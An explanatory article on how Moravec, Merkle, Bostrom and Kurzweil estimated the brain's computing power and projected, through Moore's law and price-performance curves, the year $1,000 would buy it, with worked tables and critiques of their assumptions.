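# The Singularity Summits and the dating of human-level computing by Moore's law

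## What the forecast claimed and how such a date is calculated

From the 1970s onward, a few engineers and futurists tried to work out the year in which computers would match the human brain. The calculation starts with an estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. Because computing gets cheaper at a fairly steady rate, one can then project the year when $1,000 will buy a computer that performs as many. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arrived at the 2020s. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, got a date around 2023.

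Many of these forecasters expected a "singularity" to follow, a time when greater-than-human intelligence changes the world too much for ordinary forecasting to work. The Singularity Summits were named after this idea. They were a yearly public conference that the nonprofit Singularity Institute founded in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Singularity Summit* page lists programmes from 2006 to 2012, so only the last three took place in the 2010s.

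### Three steps, one curve

For a singularity to happen, hardware has to match the brain's computing power, somebody has to find software that makes the hardware think, and the thinking machine then has to surpass people. The forecasters projected a trend only for the hardware.

The forecasters were fairly open that fast enough hardware would not be enough by itself. Kurzweil calls brain-level hardware a "necessary but not sufficient" condition and turns to brain scanning for the software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) extrapolated the speed of the best supercomputers and got a range of years for each estimate of the brain's computing power. His estimate of how long neuroscience would need to supply the software was "a wild guess: something like fifteen years." In a postscript from 2000, he added that software progress "is more difficult to quantify".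 Forecasters could extrapolate hardware progress because it had a unit and a century of past values, but they had neither for software.

The forecasters based their case for machines surpassing human level on what computers can already do. Kurzweil writes that a machine at human level "will necessarily soar past it", because computers can copy a learned skill in seconds, recall facts exactly and run far faster than neurons. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, comes closest to a calculation. If speed keeps doubling every two years, then fourteen years after the first human-level machine there could be machines that think more than a hundred times faster than people (seven doublings make 128). This calculation covers only speed, and nobody knows when the fourteen years would start. Bostrom also allows that AI research might run into diminishing returns, and sees "no clear way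 of predicting which way it will go".

### Moore's law and what it counted

Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady interval, which has been about two years since the 1970s. Its first version was narrower and was based on manufacturing costs.

Packing more components onto a chip spreads the fixed costs over more of them, but it also raises the share of chips that are defective, so at any given time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50 and observed that it had been doubling roughly every year. He extended the trend for ten years and predicted 65,000 components by 1975, about what sixteen yearly doublings give from a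 single transistor in 1959. His line went through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, analyzed the causes of this growth. He credited larger chips with a 20-fold gain since 1959 and finer lines with a 32-fold gain. Together those make a 640-fold gain, compared with a total of about 65,000-fold. He attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He based the new rate on what had driven past growth and how long each cause could last, rather than just fitting a line to past data.

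Many people also attribute a doubling time of 18 months to Moore, but he told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, "I never said 18 months." Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* reports Moore's account that a colleague at Intel arrived at the figure by combining the two-year doubling of transistor counts with the rising clock speed of processors.

### Why the futurists counted dollars

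To predict when researchers will be able to afford as much computing power as a brain has, a forecaster needs to know both speed and price, and a transistor count includes neither. The futurists therefore tracked price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, usually $1,000. Kurzweil preferred it because it also includes gains from better computer design, such as working on several instructions at once, that don't depend on smaller transistors. Bostrom expected future gains to come partly from running many processors in parallel, and he proposed restating Moore's law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Price-performance can also be calculated for machines built before the chip, so Moravec could start his curve in 1900, with mechanical calculators.

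Tuomi traces how writers stretched Moore's law from the number of components on a chip to the chip's processing power, then to the power of whole computers, and finally to the price of that power. Each extension might be true, but each needs its own evidence, because Moore's data cover only components.

Moravec chose $1,000 for economic reasons. He noted that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, but that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He argued that humanlike machines would make sense once they cost less than humans, which he put at about $1,000 for the "brain". *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, finds this threshold hard to understand, because a $1,000 brain that works 40 hours a week for a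 few years costs about $0.16 an hour and could earn at least several hundred times as much. The objection seems right, and it affects the date, since a buyer willing to pay $100,000 would get the same computing power years earlier.

### Units and precision

Older sources give computer speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or cps (calculations per second). Newer ones mostly use FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), where a floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation. An operation is not a fixed amount of work, so treating all of these units as "operations per second" and converting only by powers of ten is imprecise, though often good enough for a rough date.

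Part of the trouble is numerical precision, the number of binary digits (bits) that a machine uses for each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, and 32 bits more than four billion. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry, so a designer can get more operations per second out of the same silicon by reducing precision. Two machines rated at a billion operations per second are far from equal if one adds 16-bit numbers and the other 64-bit numbers. The economist William Nordhaus (2007) describes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* how Moravec tried to correct for this by measuring the information a machine delivers per second. Moravec's score rises with the length of the numbers and the size of the memory, and falls as the average time per operation increases. That average is based on a mix of seven additions to one multiplication.

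The kind of operation counted can move a forecast by years. For 2000 onward, Kurzweil's curve is based on the simple calculations of a neural network, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He estimates that this switch shifts the date by about six years. The unit of measurement can also change the growth rate. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in which computing per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years in MIPS, but only every 7.7 years in FLOP/s. At those rates, a hundred-thousandfold gain takes 28 years in MIPS and 38.5 years in FLOP/s.

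### The formula and a worked table

Once a forecaster has chosen a unit of computing, they can calculate the date from three numbers: how much computing $1,000 buys now, how much the brain is assumed to need, and how long price-performance takes to double.

**years to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)**

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the starting level. A fair round figure for the starting level is 10⁹ operations per second per $1,000 in the year 2000, since Bostrom gives about 1,000 MIPS for a high-range personal computer of that year. Moravec's estimate of the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, is 100,000 times higher, so reaching it takes 16.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 18 months, the wait is 24.9 years and the date is 2025. A target of 10¹⁶, half of Kurzweil's estimate, takes 23.3 doublings.

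| Target (operations per second per $1,000) | Doublings from 10⁹ | Doubling every year | Every 1.5 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 16.6 | 2017 | 2025 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ | 23.3 | 2023 | 2035 | 2047 |

The two targets differ by a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings. That adds about 7 years if computing power doubles every year and 13 if it doubles every two years. Slowing the doubling time from one year to two has a larger effect because it lengthens every doubling. It delays the lower target by 17 years and the higher by 23. With yearly doublings, an estimate of the brain's computing power would have to be too low by a factor of 100,000 to delay the lower target by as much.

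Kurzweil wrote that errors of orders of magnitude about the brain shift the date by relatively few years. Bostrom estimated that a tenfold error would shift it by three to five years, which is what the formula gives for doubling times of 12 and 18 months. Both are right as long as computing power keeps doubling at the same pace. The same arithmetic applies to the budget, so paying $100,000 instead of $1,000 brings the date forward by 6.6 doublings.

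So the date depends heavily on the doubling time, and in 2000 the record supported every column of the table. Moravec reported a doubling every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The growth rates in Nordhaus vary even more. They imply that computing per dollar doubled every 2.4 years between the 1970s and 1980s, every 11 months between the 1980s and 1990s, and every 14 months from then to the early 2000s.

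Price statistics suggested slower progress. Tuomi collects studies that adjust computer prices for quality. Up to about 1990, they mostly show prices falling by 20 to 30 percent a year, which halves them every 23 to 37 months. (Tuomi's figure of 32 to 45 months treats the falls as growth rates.) Many of these studies infer quality from a computer's components, whereas Nordhaus measures how fast machines perform standard tasks. His measure is closer to what the forecasters wanted to know, and it supports the faster rates for the 1990s. But it gives no reason to expect that pace to last for another two or three decades.

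The table also helps explain why Moravec and Kurzweil both named the 2020s even though their estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 200. Moravec's date fits a doubling time of about 18 months, while Kurzweil's requires about a year.

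## 1974 to 1998: Hans Moravec measures the brain in computer instructions

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second grew out of a practical problem he faced as a graduate student at Stanford in the early 1970s, while working on programs that judge distance by comparing two views of a scene. His computer, a PDP-10 mainframe, ran just under a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that this was far too slow to judge distance in real time, let alone do the work of a whole nervous system.

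His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed, arguing that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. Moravec remembered him joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a 1978 version that lists 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

### The argument with McCarthy

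In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that the PDP-10 computer was about a million times less powerful than the brain. For vision, he counted running one simple filter over a million-pixel image as one step. He assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand such filters to each image and handles ten images a second, which makes 10,000 steps a second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one step, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. For the whole brain, he treated each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that can flip every millisecond, and calculated that together they could generate about a million times as much information as a PDP-10 could at most.

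In a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec tried to explain why AI researchers ignored this gap. He blamed wishful thinking and a fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding if anyone mentioned the gap.

McCarthy answered within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought that existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. But he acknowledged that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

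His best point was that a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one, given enough time. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to show it on a single picture.

This refutes Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which McCarthy called "simply false". It is a weaker objection to the case for faster machines, because nobody gets a vision program right the first time, and a researcher who waits two days for each result can run fewer than 200 trials a year. Moravec's essay similarly argues that with more computing power, researchers could compare rival methods by experiment instead of looking for shortcuts that might not exist.

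Neither McCarthy nor Moravec changed his mind. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If a program needed a great deal of computation to match people, he took that as proof that its designers did not understand the task. Moravec argued in *ripples and puddles* that this view can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. They were partly discussing different tasks.

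### Whether AI follows the hardware

By 1998 Moravec had more evidence. He pointed out that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. It stayed there because AI researchers kept moving to cheaper machines, and each cut in price used up the gain in price-performance. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), they used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations late in that decade. After 1990 prices stopped falling, and the power available to AI programs rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

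Robots improved as computers got faster. Around 1980 the Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle, took five hours to cover 30 meters, as Moravec (2000) reports in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. In 1995 Carnegie Mellon's Navlab V crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 percent of the time. Moravec arranged thirty years of such results by computer speed. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 MIPS a complex gray patch, and at 100 MIPS a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 for finding objects in clutter.

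The steps are approximate. The 1998 paper puts Navlab's long road trips at 100 MIPS, but in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, December 1999), Moravec describes a system built around a 25-MIPS laptop.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the pattern proved much. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) noted that many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech, handwriting and image analysis because these fields seemed to depend on processor speed. They chose problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress on such problems to track hardware. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases but held that computing power was currently "the pacing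 factor for AI".

Hanson also asked whether, if computing power sets the pace, a funder should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers have ordinary workstations, the cost of computing halves every year, and their machines reach the brain's level in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and spends the savings on hardware, that happens in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a large concession, because if progress takes many people trying many things, hardware only fixes the earliest possible date, and the actual date depends on how long the trying takes.

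### The retina as a conversion factor

To estimate how much power would be enough, Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system whose work engineers could already program. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells feed layers of neurons that pick out edges and motion, and about a million nerve fibers carry the results to the brain. Robot-vision programs also detect edges and motion, so he could count the instructions they used.

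- Each fiber reports on one patch of the image, which makes a million detections per image. The retina handles about ten images a second.
- A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.

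In 2000 Moravec called the last step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

One reason is that the retina may not be typical nerve tissue. In the 1998 commentary, Anders Sandberg objected that it is highly optimized and nearly flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computational match for it. He thought the resulting estimate could be too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so it may have evolved to pack in more computation than usual, but tissue without that constraint may have evolved better designs. Bostrom expected the retina to be the more efficient of the two, since evolution has had ample opportunity to optimize a low-level task like edge detection. In a 2005 postscript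 he added that a similar calculation for early hearing also gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. This gives the estimate some support, although early hearing is also low-level sensing.

The calculation also assumes that the vision code does the same job as the retina. This seems fair for edges and motion, to within a small factor (Moravec's 100 instructions had become "a few hundred" by 2000), but it is much harder to defend for the rest of the brain. A rate of 10¹⁴ operations per second gives each of 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, admits that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. A programmer has to know what a group does to write such a program,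 and Bostrom noted that neuroscientists did not know this for the cortex.

Moravec's estimate depends most on his choice to scale by volume. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10¹² instead of 10¹⁴. Moravec defended volume by arguing that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. Sandberg thought volume was a poor guide because the two tissues differ so much in structure. He concluded that Moravec's total might be ten or a hundred times too small, but Sandberg's own neuron counts imply that it is too large. The volumes are also uncertain. The dimensions in the 1998 paper make the brain at least 30,000 times as large as the retina. In 1999 Moravec counted only the layer of the retina that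 processes images, about 0.02 grams, and got a ratio of 75,000 by weight.

Moravec checked his estimate against one outside case, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs use about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

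### How the estimate and the date moved

The retina method was Moravec's second attempt at measuring the brain. His 2004 account gives the whole sequence.

| When | Operations per second | Basis | Machine and price | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in brains and circuits | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
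| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | The same | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories received | About 20 years later |
| 1988, in *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neurons | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998, in *Robot* | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between the first row and the last, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, and his date for human-level computing moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. Most of the delay comes from assuming a smaller budget. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, but by the end of the decade he could see that nobody would fund one. Cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 requires the price of computing to halve about 21 times, and the higher brain estimate requires another 6.6 halvings. At 18 months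 per halving, the smaller budget adds about 32 years and the higher brain estimate adds about 10.

*Mind Children* is more specific than his recollection of it. The book predicted that $10 million supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and that $1,000 personal computers would reach that speed by 2030. By 2004, Virginia Tech had already linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine of that speed for about $6 million.

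The 2004 account leaves out a forecast from the 1976 essay that went badly wrong. Moravec expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within ten years, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million machines, each nearly as powerful as a PDP-10. By the figures in his 1998 paper, a mid-1980s workstation cost about $10,000 and ran at 1 MIPS, so a million dollars bought about a hundred of them. He had extrapolated a real trend in the price of transistors, then added a tenfold drop because he expected a boom in cheap processors.

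### From hardware to robots

All of these dates are for hardware. Moravec's dates for robots that rival people are later and less precise. The subtitle of the Scientific American article gives 2050 as the date by which robots will start rivaling human intelligence, while in the text Moravec expects a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. His hardware arithmetic in the article is also loose. He writes that computing power at a given price doubled every year in the 1990s and that the present pace would close the millionfold gap to the brain in 30 or 40 years, but at one doubling a year it would take 20.

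Moravec predicted successive generations of robots before 2040. By 2010, lizardlike machines with 5,000 MIPS might carry out chores exactly as programmed. Mouselike ones with 100,000 MIPS would learn from reward and punishment, and monkeylike ones with 5 million MIPS would rehearse tasks in simulation. Sales of each generation would pay for work on the next. This is a reasonable account of how somebody might develop the software, but he never calculated how long each stage would take.

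In the article from 2000, Moravec compared the memory of large computers with the number of neurons in the largest-brained animals of each era. He found that computer memory grew as much in a decade as nervous systems did in a hundred million years, and concluded that engineers were "re-evolving mind" at ten million times the original speed. This was the closest he came to giving a rate for the growth of skill, but he was comparing bits of storage with neurons, so this too is a hardware trend.

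Moravec said that if his assumption was wrong, people would someday find animal or human skills that robots still lacked even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. This is a fair test in principle, but he set no deadline for the software, so he could always attribute a missing skill to unfinished programming.

### Counting energy and synapses instead

Other writers tried to measure the brain without relying on the retina. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from the brain's power consumption, which he took as 25 watts and rounded down to 10 watts for useful signaling. A nerve impulse travels along an insulated fiber in jumps of about a millimeter, and he calculated from the fiber's electrical properties that each jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Ten watts can therefore power at most 2 × 10¹⁵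 jumps a second.

To convert jumps into operations, he needed the distance between synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals another. People can recognize an image in about a tenth of a second, which is enough time for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses in a row and travel roughly 100 millimeters. That is about one synapse per millimeter, or about one per jump, so the limit is also about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations a second. This method is attractive because it requires no theory of what the brain is computing. For the same reason, it can only give an upper limit on signaling, which may be far higher than the amount of useful computation.

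Merkle compared the result with estimates from two other methods. He multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by ten impulses a second to get 10¹⁶. His own version of the retina calculation gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴. He assumed 100 repetitions a second where Moravec assumed ten, and he scaled by the number of neurons in the brain, which he could only estimate as between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². He settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

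Bostrom's upper estimate, from his 1998 paper, is higher still. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower estimate.

| Method | Source | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by neurons | Merkle | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Retina, scaled by volume | Moravec | 10¹⁴ |
| Energy per nerve impulse | Merkle | At most 2 × 10¹⁵ |
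| Synapses and firing rate | Merkle | 10¹⁶ |
| Synapses, firing rate and bits per signal | Bostrom | 10¹⁷ |

Estimates based on counting events in the brain are higher than those based on what the tissue achieves. Sandberg got 10¹⁶ too, by counting signals between small columns of cortex. Moravec replied that only the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it."

Bostrom projected that the best supercomputers would reach the lower estimate, 10¹⁴, between 2004 and 2008, and the higher estimate, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024. The earlier year in each range assumes a doubling every 12 months, and the later year a doubling every 18. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such a machine. His dates for 10¹⁴ are about two decades earlier than Moravec's because he considered the most expensive computer in the world, while Moravec waited for one that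 cost $1,000. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, and his dates for the higher estimate all fall after that. In 2008 he added that superintelligence had less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033.

Bostrom also saw a problem with using the lower number at all. A machine can reach human level with 10¹⁴ operations per second only if its programmers can replace each group of a thousand neurons with code that does the same work with much less computation. He pointed out that they may not learn how to do this until after they have built a whole artificial brain neuron by neuron. In that case the first human-level machine would need closer to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Moravec's figure would apply only to later ones.

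## 1999 to 2005: Kurzweil's curve and the years he read from it

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was much higher than Moravec's, but he still predicted an early date because he expected computing power to grow faster. He argued that the doubling time keeps getting shorter, and he had a theory to explain why.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil called the theory the law of accelerating returns, and it rests on two feedback loops. Engineers use existing computers to design better ones, so each improvement helps produce the next. Society also spends more on computing as it gets cheaper, which speeds up progress. The first loop alone would make computing power double at a fixed interval. With the second, the growth rate also rises exponentially, which Kurzweil called "double" exponential growth.

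Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart in his 2001 essay that plotted speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines used in the 1890 and 1900 US censuses. The points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time would have produced a straight line. He concluded that speed per $1,000 had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he was writing.

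He explained the one-year figure with Moore's law. Each time the number of transistors on a chip doubles, electrons have shorter distances to travel, so the circuits also run twice as fast. Computing power therefore quadruples in two years. So the steepest part of his curve depends on chips getting faster as well as denser.

The 49 machines belong to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil thought each followed an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off as it reached its limits. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes, for example, until smaller ones could no longer hold a vacuum, and then switched to transistors. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a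 few atoms wide.

Kurzweil thought growth would continue because chips were still flat, and engineers could move to three-dimensional circuits like those in the brain. He estimated that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) added that the pressure to find a replacement grows as the limits of the current technology become apparent, and that dozens of projects were already working on three-dimensional computing.

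Four successful transitions between computing technologies are some evidence that engineers will manage a fifth, but they are a small sample and don't show how quickly the next technology will be ready. In 2001 three-dimensional circuits existed only as small demonstrations. A gap of several years between the end of one S-curve and the steep part of the next would push back every date predicted after it.

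Kurzweil also applied the law beyond computing, to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". He claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That figure matches a sum that counts each whole decade at the rate reached at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years. The bigger problem is that neither number can be checked, because nobody has a unit for progress in general. Kurzweil took his hardware dates from computing speed per dollar, which does have a unit.

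### The brain estimate and the fitted formula

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections between neurons, where he thought most of the computation happens. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate is the same type as Merkle's 10¹⁶ and Bostrom's 10¹⁷. Kurzweil used a tenth as many connections as Merkle but twenty times as many events per second, so their results agree partly by luck. He called his figure "conservatively high", but Bostrom's was more than twelve times as high before rounding.

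To project the cost of that much computing, Kurzweil fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data:

**log₁₀(operations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11**

The exponent on 3.4 is the number of centuries since 1900. Because the left side is a logarithm, a first term that grew linearly would give ordinary exponential growth. The first term instead grows exponentially, by a factor of 3.4 per century, so the curve is a double exponential.

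| Year | Logarithm | Operations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 0.1 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 years |

The formula fits the doubling times that Kurzweil read from his chart. It gives an average of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966. For the years after 2000, it predicts that computing will keep improving faster than it had over any earlier long period.

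It is harder to tell what kind of operation the formula counts. From 2000 onward, Kurzweil's curve is supposed to count the simpler calculations of a neural network, which would raise the count a hundredfold, but the formula does not seem to include this increase. Its value for 2000 is only two and a half times the 1,000 MIPS of a high-range personal computer of that year, when it should be closer to 10¹¹. A smooth curve also cannot contain a sudden hundredfold jump. If the increase were applied to the formula's values, a $1,000 computer would match his brain estimate in 2017 instead of 2023.

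### The dates

Without the discount, the formula reproduces all four dates Kurzweil listed in the 2001 essay. The last column of the table below shows when the same milestones would arrive if computing power kept doubling every 1.2 years, the formula's rate for 2000. "All human brains" means ten billion brains.

| Milestone | Operations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's date | With a constant doubling time |
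|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2027 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10²¹ | 2037 | 2047 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2049 | 2067 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10³¹ | 2059 | 2087 |

The acceleration brings the first date forward by only four years, but the last by 28. So someone who rejects the law of accelerating returns can still get a date in the 2020s for the first milestone if they treat the rapid growth of the late 1990s as normal. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing Tuomi's work, noted that the doubling time might be closer to three years, and that this matters greatly for forecasts that look as far ahead as Kurzweil's. With a constant doubling time of three years, the first milestone would arrive around 2069.

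The double exponential also reduces how far an error about the brain shifts the predicted date. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil lowered his estimate to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which he thought would be enough to reproduce what each brain region does. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. On his curve this thousandfold increase delays the date by less than nine years. If computing power doubled every two years, the delay would be twenty years.

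Kurzweil gave several other dates for the same milestone. They differ by about four years.

| Where | Brain estimate | Date for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2019 |
| 2001 essay, list of dates | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2023 |
| 2001 essay, discussion of supercomputers | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020 |
| 2005 book, main text | 10¹⁶ | About 2020 |
| 2005 book, appendix | 10¹⁶ | About 2023 |
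| 2009 interview | 10¹⁶ | 2019 |

In one place the 1999 book gives a 2019 price of $4,000 instead of the $1,000 Kurzweil used in his own summary of the book. The difference is only two doublings, or about two years on his curve. In *The Singularity*, a talk from around 2001, Kurzweil put the milestone "about twenty years" away. The last row comes from the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), where he expected conventional silicon to be enough.

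Kurzweil's published formula supports a date around 2023. By that formula, $1,000 buys about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2019, a thirty-sixth of his original target of 2 × 10¹⁶. Halving the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ moves the date by less than a year, so it can't explain the spread in his dates. The earlier dates would make sense if he was counting part of the neural-network discount, but he doesn't give a calculation for them.

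He also expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010. IBM was then building Blue Gene, which he expected to reach 10¹⁵ operations per second by 2005, a twentieth of his estimate for the brain. All these dates are for hardware. In the summary of the 1999 book, he allowed another ten years for the software, until 2029, and expected researchers to get much of it by copying the brain.

The main text of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) also contains a slower projection than the formula in its appendix, so Kurzweil apparently used two different curves. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for his best-known date, a singularity in 2045. One step is that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ operations per second in the early 2030s. The formula reaches that level in 2026 and is more than a hundred times higher by 2032.

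### The derivation

Kurzweil wanted to show that the double exponential follows from his theory and is more than a convenient shape. His model has two main quantities. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers design computers with computers:

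- V = c₁W
- dW/dt = c₂V = c₁c₂W

A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, so this version gives a constant doubling time. He then added spending on computation, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially as well:

- N = c₃e^(c₄t)
- dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

The growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to spending, so it rises exponentially, and the solution is a true double exponential. The argument is sound up to this point.

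In the 2001 essay, however, Kurzweil printed the wrong solution. He gave V as a constant times (a^(bt))^(ct), where a, b and c are constants, and called it a double exponential. When a power is raised to another power, the exponents multiply, so his expression equals a^(bct²), an exponential of t squared whose growth rate rises only linearly over time.

The difference becomes large over several decades. A curve of the printed type that passes through the fitted formula's values for 1900, 1950 and 2000 reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2027 instead of 2023, and 2 × 10²⁶ in 2060 instead of 2049. The error doesn't affect Kurzweil's published dates, since he calculated them from the fitted formula, which has the correct shape. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil 2005) has the right solution but doesn't mention the change. In the acknowledgments, Kurzweil thanks Paul Linsay for a thorough review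 of the mathematics.

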